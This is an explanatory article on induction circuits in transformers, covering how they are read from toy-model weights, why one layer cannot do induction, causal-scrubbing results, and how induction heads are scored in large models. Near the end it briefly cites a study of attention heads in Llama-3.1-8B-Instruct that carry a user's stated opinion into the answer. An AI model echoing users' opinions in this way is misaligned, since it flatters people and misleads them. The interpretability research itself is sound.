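# Inference circuits discovered in toy transformer models and their measurement in large language models

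## Transformers, circuits and what is being measured

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible continuation is. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts. No programmer writes down the steps by which the model arrives at an answer. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those steps from the weights and from the values the network computes along the way. Much of the field's firmest knowledge concerns inference, which here means computing an answer from the prompt while the weights stay fixed. Much of that knowledge comes from toy models, which are networks small or simple enough for a researcher to analyse in full. It is harder to establish whether the same mechanisms operate in the models people actually use, although toy and large models share an architecture,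 the transformer.

### From text to probabilities

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. The way words are split can look odd. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the Anthropic paper that supplied much of the field's terminology, gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token after a space but otherwise two, "R" and "alph".

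At each position the model outputs one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is one half and 2.3 when it is one tenth.

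At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, which it updates between reading the token and producing the logits. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives the vector's length as 768 entries in the smallest version of the model and 12,288 in the largest. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which represents that token alone. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running total, the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far, the residual stream. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final total into logits. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can work out how much a single component contributed to the logit of a single token, although a rescaling step complicates the calculation.

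A standard layer contains several attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads carry information from one position to another, while the MLP processes each position separately. The MLP multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the neurons.

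### What an attention head computes

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and gave the formula for attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked into matrices. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score. Dividing the scores by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key, keeps them from growing with d_k. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. In a language model, a mask rules out later positions, so each prediction depends only on the text before it.

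Elhage and colleagues rewrote this in a form that is slower to run and easier to interpret. Let x_i be the residual stream at the current position and x_j the stream at an earlier one. The query is W_Q x_i, the key is W_K x_j and the value is W_V x_j, and a fourth matrix, W_O, maps the result back to the width of the stream. Leaving out the constant √d_k, and writing A_ij for the attention weight from i to j, substitution gives:

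score from i to j = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

output at i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

Only two matrix products remain. W_Qᵀ W_K is the core of the QK circuit, which determines which positions the head attends to. W_O W_V is the core of the OV circuit, which determines what the head adds to the residual stream when it attends to a position. Researchers can study the two circuits separately. If they record the attention weights and hold them fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its input.

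Separating the QK and OV circuits can cause errors. Suppose one head in a one-layer model makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. The QK circuit directs attention from "in" and "at" back to "keep", but what the OV circuit then carries over depends only on "keep". The same head must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this type in their models' weights.

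### Circuits, and the case for starting small

From here on, "circuit" means a set of connected components that carries out a particular computation. This is a wider sense than in "QK circuit" and "OV circuit", which are parts of a single head. The connections run through the residual stream, where one head adds its output and a later head's queries, keys or values depend on that output. The best-known example is the induction circuit, in which heads in two different layers together continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt.

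Calling a set of network components a circuit is an empirical claim that those components perform a particular computation and that the rest of the network matters little for it. This is very hard to check in an enormous network, so Elhage and colleagues began with transformers of zero, one and two layers, typically with 12 heads per layer and no MLPs. These models had so few parts that the researchers could multiply out the paths from input token to output logit and inspect the resulting tables, although a single table for one head still had about 2.5 billion entries.

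Toy models can also have known training data. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) generated artificial inputs for very small networks, so they knew exactly how many properties each input could have and how often each one occurred. Sometimes the researcher also knows a correct algorithm. One of the functions in that study was the absolute value, for which it is easy to write down a correct procedure and compare it with what the network learned.

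The simplification leaves out MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) describes its lack of progress on MLPs as a major weakness.

### What a large model adds

The most obvious difference is the number of parts. The middle rows below come from the list of models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), and the last row comes from Brown and colleagues.

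| Model | Layers | Attention heads in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-layer toy model | 2 | 24 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 6 | 48 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 32 | 1,024 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.6 billion parameters | 48 | 1,200 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 96 | 9,216 |

The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of parts. The toy model has 144 pairs with one head from each layer, while GPT-3 has about 42 million pairs of heads in different layers, not counting chains of three. Many of those heads also have MLPs between them. MLPs are nonlinear, so multiplying matrices no longer gives the combined effect of a path that runs through one.

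Another difficulty is that one component may serve several unrelated purposes. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers often model it as a direction in the space of the network's internal values. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with d. By using nearly perpendicular directions, a network can represent more features than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes interference, where one active feature makes others look slightly active too.

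Elhage and colleagues showed the effect by training a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present together, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The network can store more features when they are rare because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere.

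*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that a network with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Removing such a neuron can disturb several computations at once, so it is hard to attribute the damage to any one of them. The toy networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) prove that superposition can happen, but the paper calls it "very unclear" how much else would carry over to real networks.

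Natural text also complicates measurement, because a model can make the same correct prediction in several ways. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that 31.7% of the 41.7 billion tokens in a training set completed a pair of adjacent tokens that repeated an earlier pair, so a model could predict them by copying. For many of these tokens, a model might equally well rely on grammar or on a phrase memorised in training, and a correct prediction does not show which it used.

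### Two meanings of in-context learning

Much of the evidence on induction heads concerns in-context learning, in which a model's predictions improve because of information in the prompt, without any change to its weights. The term refers to two different measurements.

One measure of in-context learning compares the loss at different points in a text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The result is normally negative because later tokens have more context before them and are easier to predict. A more negative number means more in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt reverse the subtraction, so that a higher number means more in-context learning, and call the result the token-loss difference.

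The other measurement is few-shot accuracy, which is accuracy on a task that the prompt demonstrates with examples. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 solved examples followed by one unsolved case. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

The two measures respond differently even to model size. Brown and colleagues found that the benefit of examples often grew with scale. Olsson and colleagues found that their loss-based score was nearly the same in a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model, once both were past an early stage of training. The larger model predicts better at every position, but most of its lead appears within the first ten tokens, so the subtraction in the score cancels it.

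The loss-based score can improve while few-shot accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model has an average loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.8 at the 500th, which gives a score of −0.2. It then learns to copy names and phrases that recur. Because long documents repeat themselves a good deal, the loss falls to 2.4 at the 500th token but only to 2.9 at the 50th. The score is now −0.5, a large improvement. This doesn't help the model complete the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", because the answer, Cairo, appears nowhere in the prompt. Better copying can at most produce Athens or Beijing, so few-shot accuracy on capitals does not improve.

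Something close to the reverse has happened in a real model. Şahin and colleagues trained two models of 1 billion parameters on the same text, but left the copyable positions out of one model's training objective. That model's token-loss difference worsened during training. Yet it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model, on 34 tasks such as word translation, where the answer normally has to come from outside the prompt. Both figures are low, and the main comparison rests on one training run of each kind, but someone who saw only the token-loss difference would have concluded that in-context learning had failed.

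### Four claims a measurement may support

When a researcher reports a toy-model mechanism in a large model, the report may amount to any of four claims:

1. A component behaves like its counterpart in the toy circuit.
2. The component affects the model's output.
3. The model needs the component for a particular behaviour.
4. The component works by the same algorithm as the toy circuit.

The order reflects how much evidence each claim usually takes, but a claim that takes more evidence can be true when one that takes less is false. For example, a component could run exactly the toy algorithm and still be dispensable because another component duplicates it.

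A head's resemblance to one in a toy model is easy to establish but also easy to overrate. The researcher feeds in a test text, records where the head attends or which tokens it makes more likely, and compares the result with the toy case. A head can match the toy case on one of these measures but not the other. Şahin and colleagues examined the ten heads in their copy-suppressed model whose attention looked most like that of induction heads, and found that six of them made the correct next token less likely.

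To show that a component affects a model's answer, researchers have to intervene on it. Ablation removes or overwrites the component's output, while activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of the model with the value from another run. If the answer changes, the component has a causal influence on it, though the change may not show which property of the component was responsible. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the strongest induction heads in 12 models, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads. But some of those induction heads also acted as function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads did about as little harm as ablating random heads.

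Ablation shows whether a component matters for a particular measure. In the same study, ablating induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than ablating function-vector heads did, at least in models above 345 million parameters, so a result on one measure does not transfer to the other. Ablation can also miss a head's contribution if another head does the same work once the first is removed. Finally, ablation tests only the finished model, which may not need something that it needed while it was learning. An altered training run like that of Şahin and colleagues tests whether an ability can develop at all when copying is weak.

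The claim of a shared algorithm concerns the steps between input and output. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model might continue with "sat" because an attention head matched the earlier "cat" and copied the token after it, or because its MLPs store the phrase from training. Both procedures produce the same output, so to tell them apart a researcher needs the intermediate values, or inputs on which the two would give different answers.

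Examining the weights can settle much of this in a two-layer model, but the evidence in large models has been more indirect. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured by how much loss falls at later tokens in the context. They called the evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and only correlational for large models. They thought a common mechanism was the simplest explanation, because so many of their measurements changed smoothly with model size. The alternative they found most compelling was that larger models have enough heads to form other combinations too, which might appear at the same point in training and together matter more than induction heads do.

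## The induction circuit as read from a toy model's weights

Researchers can check which algorithm a small enough attention-only transformer runs by reading its weights. Elhage and colleagues did this with a technique they called path expansion. They wrote the model as a product of its layers and expanded that product into a sum, where each term describes one route from an input token to an output logit. To simplify the algebra, they left out bias terms and layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's input from the residual stream.

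### One term for each path

Let e_i be the embedding of the token at position i and W_U the unembedding matrix. A transformer with no layers has only one path:

logits at i = W_U e_i

A model whose output depends only on the current token can, at best, learn how often each token follows each other token. These frequencies are called bigram statistics. For example, "Obama" is likely to follow "Barack". Larger transformers also have a direct path from the current token to the output, which often supplies token pairs that no general rule of grammar would predict.

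A layer of attention adds one term for each head. With W_OV short for W_O W_V, and h numbering the heads:

logits at i = W_U e_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W_OV^h e_j

Elhage and colleagues described each head as a table of skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram consists of an earlier token, a gap of any length, the current token and the next token. In one they found, an earlier "Israel" makes "nes" more likely after "K", as in "Knesset", Israel's parliament. The tables do not give the exact size of each effect, because the softmax makes the attention weight on one position depend on the scores of all the others.

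Most heads in the one-layer models devoted much of their capacity to copying. Some handled words that are sometimes split into two tokens, such as "Ralph". At the fragment "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and makes "alph" more likely. This resembles induction, but it works only for combinations stored in the weights during training. The model has no general rule for repeating a pair of tokens that did not appear together in training.

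With two layers of 12 heads and the attention weights held fixed, the expansion has 169 terms: the direct path, 24 paths through one head, and 144 paths through a head in each layer. In the last group, a second-layer head copies information that a first-layer head has already moved, which is called V-composition. An earlier head's output can also enter a later head's keys (K-composition) or queries (Q-composition). Both change where the later head attends, so they can produce attention patterns that no one-layer model has.

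Elhage and colleagues measured the value of the 144 two-head paths by running the model three times. They recorded the attention weights in an ordinary run and reused them in the other two. In the second run they saved each head's output without adding it to the residual stream, which left only the direct path. In the third they added the saved outputs to the stream, which restored the paths through one head but not through two. The loss in the third run was close to the full model's, so V-composition mattered little. Most of the heads' benefit came from single heads in the second layer.

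"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" looked for K-composition by multiplying a later head's QK matrix by an earlier head's OV matrix and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices. The published diagram showed one first-layer head feeding the keys of several second-layer heads, and no other significant composition. The code behind the diagram had a bug, which was discovered after publication. The corrected diagram kept this main connection but added others, and it showed that two induction heads also relied on a first-layer head attending to the last several tokens.

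### From composition to induction

The first-layer head in the main connection attends mostly to the token just before the current one, and so it is called a previous-token head. Suppose it attends there exclusively, and let P be its OV matrix. After the first layer, leaving out the other heads, the residual stream at position j is

x_j = e_j + P e_(j−1)

The position now holds its own token and, in a different form, the token before it. With W_QK short for W_Qᵀ W_K, a second-layer head computes the score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, which expands into four terms:

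- e_iᵀ W_QK e_j compares the current token with the token at j, as a one-layer model does.
- e_iᵀ W_QK P e_(j−1) compares the current token with the token before j. This is K-composition.
- (P e_(i−1))ᵀ W_QK e_j compares the token before the current one with the token at j. This is Q-composition.
- (P e_(i−1))ᵀ W_QK P e_(j−1) compares the two preceding tokens with each other, and uses both kinds of composition.

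To attend as induction requires, a head needs only the K-composition term. If that term is large whenever the current token is the same as the token preceding the attended position, the head attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Its OV circuit then has to make the attended token more likely as the next token.

The prompt "A B x y A" can illustrate the circuit with invented numbers. It is preceded, at position 0, by the start marker that Elhage and colleagues placed before every text. The previous-token head writes each token's predecessor into the stream at that token's position: the start marker at position 1, A at position 2, B at position 3, x at position 4 and y at position 5. The induction head gives a score of 8 to any position whose stored predecessor equals the current token, 4 to the start marker and 0 to everything else. When it attends fully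 to a token, it adds 5 to that token's logit, but attending to the start marker adds nothing.

At positions 1 to 4, no position within reach has the current token as its predecessor. Position 3 does store B, for example, but the mask hides it from position 2. The head therefore puts between 93% and 98% of its attention on the start marker and adds less than 0.1 to any logit. The trained induction heads also attended to the start marker when they had no match. At position 5 the current token is A again, and there is a match:

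| Position | Token | Stored predecessor | Score from position 5 | Attention weight | Added to the token's logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | start marker | none | 4 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 1 | A | start marker | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |
| 2 | B | A | 8 | 0.981 | 4.90 |
| 3 | x | B | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |
| 4 | y | x | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |
| 5 | A | y | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |

If the vocabulary contains only A, B, x and y, and their logits started out equal, the probability of B rises from 25% to 98%. Position 1 receives almost no attention, although it holds the same token as position 5. A head that matched the current token directly would attend to position 1 and predict another A. If the prompt had contained both "A B" and "A C", the head would have split its attention about equally between B and C.

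The procedure does not depend on which tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested this by repeating a sequence of random tokens three times, so that ordinary word frequencies could not help predict the next token. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the earlier copy.

The two-head circuit is also sufficient for induction. In *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation*, Rousell wrote it in a small programming language and compiled it into transformer weights. When A recurred after an earlier AB, the compiled model gave B a logit of 1.04 and other tokens about −0.04.

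### A test for copying and matching

The table for a head's OV circuit is too large to inspect entry by entry, so Elhage and colleagues summarised it with the eigenvalues of M = W_U W_OV W_E, where W_E is the matrix of token embeddings. An eigenvector of M is a combination of tokens v for which Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. When λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination, which is a form of copying. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were clearly copying.

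The calculation takes little compute because the products XY and YX have the same nonzero eigenvalues. A head works in 64 dimensions, so the nonzero eigenvalues of the 50,000 × 50,000 matrix can be computed from a 64 × 64 matrix.

Positive eigenvalues show copying only on average, though. Consider two tokens and the matrix

M = [ −1  2 ; −3  4 ]

where each column lists what attending to one token does to the two logits. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to the first token lowers its own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues knew of such cases and treated the test as strong evidence rather than proof. They also checked the diagonal of the real tables, which shows each token's effect on itself, and found mostly positive entries.

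An induction head's OV circuit has to copy tokens and its K-composition term has to match identical tokens, so both matrices should have positive eigenvalues. In the two-layer model, the eigenvalues of both were strongly positive for all the induction heads. The researchers had selected these heads partly for their large K-composition, which created some risk of circular reasoning. But a large matrix product can just as easily have negative eigenvalues, and the selection did not favour heads that copy.

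### Why one layer is not enough

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a related limit in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. At each position, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. For a one-layer transformer with h heads, m-dimensional vectors and p bits of precision to solve this for every sequence of length n, the product hmp must grow at least in proportion to n, even with an alphabet of three symbols.

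The proof uses the transformer as a way for Alice to send a message to Bob. Alice holds k bits, and Bob holds a number saying which of them he needs. Alice doesn't know his number and can send only one message, so she has to send at least k bits. They build a sequence in which each of Alice's bits follows a symbol chosen by Bob. He puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is "0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?". The correct induction output at the end is 0, the bit Bob wanted.

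In one layer of attention, each position's score and value depend only on the token there, its position and the final question mark. Alice can therefore add up her own positions' share of each head's output without knowing Bob's number. She sends Bob the weighted average of her values and their total weight, and he adds his own share and finishes the computation. The message is a constant times hmp bits long. It must carry k bits, and n = 2k + 1, so hmp must grow with n. The argument fails with a second layer, because the first layer can mark the bit that follows Bob's question mark before the second layer takes its average.

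The theorem allows any positional encoding and any computation after the attention step, so adding an MLP at the end would not help. It assumes limited precision and a correct answer on every possible input. It is also asymptotic and does not set a useful limit for models of ordinary size. A one-layer model with 12 heads, 768-dimensional vectors and 16-bit numbers has hmp of about 147,000, far above the 2,048-token context of Elhage and colleagues' toy models. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why one-layer models of that size fail to develop induction.

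In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), Bietti and colleagues constructed an induction circuit with one head in each of two layers. Sanford and colleagues report that Bietti's group could train two-layer models to solve a version of the task but had difficulty with one-layer models. The two-layer solution needs a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and its precision has to grow only with the logarithm of the input length. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) also proves that one head per layer is enough. The first layer needs only relative position, and the second needs only the similarity between tokens.

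Harder versions of the task don't always need more layers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to heads that match the last k tokens instead of one, for any k. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) covers chained look-ups, where each look-up starts from the token the previous one found. In the string "baebcabebdea", ordinary induction on the final "a" gives "b", because "b" followed the previous "a". A second look-up from that "b" gives "c", because "c" followed the "b" before it. Sanford and colleagues describe a proof that chained look-ups do need more layers, with the number growing at least logarithmically with the number of look-ups, if an unproven conjecture about parallel computation holds.

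### A different circuit in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues reported evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 use positions instead of shifted keys. GPT-2 adds a position embedding, a vector that identifies a place in the text, to each token's embedding. An early head can therefore copy a position from one place to another, as it might copy a token.

In "A B x y A", a duplicate-token head at position 5 attends to the earlier A and copies its position, 1, into the residual stream. The induction head's query matrix turns the vector for position 1 into the vector for position 2. The induction head then attends to position 2 and copies the B there, as before. Olsson and colleagues called this mechanism pointer arithmetic, by analogy with programs that add one to a memory address. It relies on Q-composition, because the duplicate-token head's output enters the induction head's query.

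| | Shifted keys | Pointer arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early head attends to | the previous token | an earlier copy of the current token |
| It copies | that token's identity | that copy's position |
| Induction head reads this through | its keys | its query |
| It matches | the current token with stored predecessors | the copied position plus one with positions |

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues could not use pointer arithmetic because they added position information only to the queries and keys, not to the residual stream. Rotary position encoding, which is common in newer language models, does the same. *Induction heads illustrated* suggests that the pointer version forms less easily even when the residual stream contains position information.

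GPT-2 also has the toy model's circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how the smallest GPT-2 model predicts one of two names, found induction heads that rely on previous-token heads through K-composition. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines one such pair, with the previous-token head in layer 4 and the induction head in layer 5. The 2022 study also found duplicate-token heads and suggested that they copy positions, but did not run all the checks needed to confirm this.

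Both circuits make position 5 attend to position 2 and predict B, so a head's attention pattern on repeated text cannot show which circuit it uses. An intervention could distinguish them. Overwriting the stored predecessor at position 2 should disrupt the shifted-key circuit and leave pointer arithmetic intact, while overwriting the copied position at position 5 should do the opposite.

### How much the simple account explains

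Even where the weights clearly contain the shifted-key circuit, they do not show how much of a head's usefulness comes from it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this with *Causal Scrubbing*, a method it published in 2022. The method treats an explanation as a claim about which internal values can be replaced without changing the model's behaviour. The researcher runs the model on one text but takes every value that is irrelevant according to the explanation from a run on another text. If the explanation is right and complete, the loss should stay the same.

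*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied this to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The researchers identified one previous-token head and two induction heads from their attention patterns. They tested predictions only after tokens for which induction tends to help more than bigram statistics do. On these the model's loss was 0.160. When the two induction heads received a different text, it rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 was the improvement to be explained, so

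share recovered = (0.213 − loss after scrubbing) / 0.053

In the simple account, the induction heads' values and queries depend only on the embedding of the token at their own position, and their keys depend only on what the previous-token head carries over from the token before. Testing these claims separately recovered 90% for values, 51% for queries and 79% for keys. Testing them together recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

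The researchers then loosened the account step by step:

| Explanation | Queries alone | Keys alone | Values alone | All together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also keep the full behaviour of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
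| Replace most of that behaviour with a specific rule | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Add a rule for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Including the other first-layer heads gave the largest gain. Many of them attend partly to the current token, which adds a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. The induction heads had evidently learned to use this copy as well as the original embedding. Because the copy carries the same information, this correction changes the circuit's connections more than its algorithm.

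Allowing three tokens changes the algorithm. The name "Dursley" consists of the tokens " D", "urs" and "ley". If both " D" and "urs" match an earlier passage, "ley" is a safer prediction than if only "urs" does. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that induction heads could match more than one token, and their corrected diagram also suggests this.

The four heads in the next row were the previous-token head and three that often attend to every copy of the current token. For example, at the last " Democratic" in one text, one of these three heads also attended to all the earlier occurrences. Because first-layer heads receive only token embeddings, the result is nearly the same as attending to the current position alone. Keeping the heads' full behaviour recovered 91% but gave little insight into what they do. Using the more specific rule that the three heads act as if they attended only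 to the current token recovered 86%.

The last row accounts for irregularities in the previous-token head. For instance, when the apostrophe in "I've" takes up two tokens, the head partly skips it and attends from "ve" to "I". Crudely dividing positions into typical and atypical brought the total to 89%.

Most of what the simple account lacked turned out to be extra inputs to the same two heads, so the 35% figure does not mean that another mechanism performs the remaining 65% of induction. The measure can also fall below zero or rise above 100%, so it is not a true fraction, and it was lower when the researchers included all tokens.

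A follow-up paper, *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), found that one of the heads does something besides induction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied a model of the same design on ordinary text and scored explanations by the absolute change in loss on each token, so that gains on some tokens could not cancel losses on others. The simple account explained 28.2%, and adding paths from nearby tokens raised this to 55.2%. Much of the remaining error fell on words such as "Newport" that had appeared earlier, even where the preceding tokens did not match. They proposed that one induction head also "parrots", making a token more likely because it has occurred before. When they allowed that head's keys to depend on the token being copied, the explained share rose to 73.5%.

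### Where reading the weights stops working

These results come from models with 16 or 24 heads and no MLPs. With attention held fixed, an attention-only model with h heads in each of n layers has (h + 1)ⁿ paths. For two layers of 12 heads that is 13², or 169. For GPT-3's 96 layers of 96 heads it would be 97⁹⁶, a number with 191 digits. Layer normalisation also makes it hard to compare the sizes of the terms for two paths, because it rescales paths by different amounts depending on the layers they pass through.

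MLPs interrupt the multiplication of weights. In a one-layer model, a researcher can still calculate how each token pushes a neuron up or down and how that neuron's output changes the logits. But connecting the two steps requires working out what the neuron represents, and Elhage and colleagues had little success with that except for some neurons near the start of a model. They estimated that attention heads and embeddings alone would explain less than a third of the parameters in a standard transformer, because many heads also interact with MLPs.

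The eigenvalue test has the same problem, because it treats a head as though it read raw token embeddings and wrote directly to the logits. A head halfway through a large model reads the combined output of many earlier layers, and later layers transform what it writes before the model makes a prediction. Such a head could copy a word's meaning, or match two phrases that share no tokens, and a table of individual tokens would not show it.

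Elhage and colleagues still expected K-composition with a previous-token head to be the basic building block of induction in large models, and the GPT-2 studies found examples of it. But in 2022 Olsson and colleagues could not reverse engineer an induction head from the weights of any model with MLPs, so for larger models they defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens.

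## Scoring attention heads in large models on repeated random text

Elhage and colleagues used "induction head" for a cluster of properties that tended to occur together in two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues' behavioural definition requires only two properties, both measured on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Neither test requires finding the previous-token head or multiplying weights through MLPs, so both work on 40-layer models as well as two-layer ones.

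### The two scores

To measure prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common in the vocabulary. They repeated the sequence four times and put a start marker in front. From the second copy onwards, every token has an earlier occurrence, so induction always has a correct target:

prefix-matching score = mean over i of Σ_{j in T(i)} A_ij

Here i runs over the positions in the repeated copies, A_ij is the attention weight from i to j, and T(i) is the set of positions just after earlier occurrences of the token at i. The score was averaged over 10 sequences.

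The published description differs from this formula in two ways. First, it omits the sum and averages single attention entries. That average could never exceed 0.5, because a token in the fourth copy has three targets whose weights add up to at most 1, yet the paper reports scores as high as 0.94. Second, it places the target before the earlier occurrence instead of after it, apparently because of a mistaken correction in September 2022. The paper also describes the target as "the token which induction would suggest comes next", which is the intended meaning.

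A small example uses four random tokens, A B C D, repeated once after a start marker at position 0. The attention weights are invented:

| Position | Token | Correct target | Attention to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | A | B at position 2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | B | C at position 3 | 0.9 |
| 7 | C | D at position 4 | 0.7 |
| 8 | D | A at position 5 | 0.6 |

The score is (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.75. Some later studies leave out the last position, because its target lies in the second copy. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, gives this formula for a sequence of N tokens repeated once:

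score = 1/(N − 1) × Σ a_{i, i−N+1}, for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

By that convention the head in the example would score 0.80. The difference all but disappears in longer sequences.

The copying test uses 25 random tokens without repetition. The researcher multiplies the head's output by the unembedding matrix, which gives its effect on each logit as if no later layer intervened. After subtracting the mean effect and setting negative values to zero, the researcher computes

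r = rise in the attended token's logit / rise in the logits of all tokens in the sample

copying score = 4r − 1

The rescaling follows from the range Olsson and colleagues give for r, 0 to 0.5. An ordinary share would run from 0 to 1, so they presumably counted the attended token twice in the denominator. If so, a head that raised all 25 tokens equally would score about −0.85, and a score of 0 would be far above chance, since it would mean that a third of the total rise went to the attended token.

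In ordinary text, a head might attend to a word because it would plausibly come next, whether or not it followed the current word earlier. Random text rules this out because, apart from the repetition, no token is more likely to come next than any other. The model also cannot have memorised the sequence in training.

In small attention-only models, both scores correlated well with measures computed from the weights. The copying score tracked the share of positive eigenvalues in the OV circuit, and the prefix-matching score tracked a similar measure of K-composition with previous-token heads. Olsson and colleagues did not repeat this check in models with MLPs. Tom Lieberum applied their criterion to public models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards, including head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL.

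### Other ways to earn a high score

A high prefix-matching score can come from shifted keys, from GPT-2's pointer arithmetic, or from the much simpler mechanism of attending a fixed distance back. If every test sequence has 50 tokens, a head that always attends 49 places back will hit every target without matching any tokens. Varying the sequence length would reveal such a head.

A head can also attend to the right place without copying the token it finds there. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry a user's stated opinion towards the answer. The study checked whether they were ordinary induction heads by comparing each head's effect on the correct token with its effect on 512 random tokens absent from the prompt. All ten scored at chance on copying. Only seven heads in the whole model passed both tests.

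*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which searches for the training texts that strengthen a given head, also supports using both tests. The search worked better when it took an induction head's output into account than when it measured only whether the head attended to the right place.

### Three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model

Olsson and colleagues went on to ask what such heads do with meaningful text. They showed three from their largest model, which has 40 layers and 13 billion parameters:

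| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal copying head, in layer 21, helped predict names and whole sentences when the opening of *Harry Potter* appeared twice. The translation head, in layer 7, processed a sentence given in English, French and German. As the model read one version, the head's attention moved along an earlier version to the word whose translation came next, jumping back and forth where the word order differed.

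The researchers tested the pattern-matching head on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The number identified which of four types the line belonged to, each pairing a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, compared with about 25% expected by chance. It often favoured these lines over lines of another type that shared a word. At "January bird", for example, it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird". The paper places this head in layer 8 in one passage and layer 26 in another.

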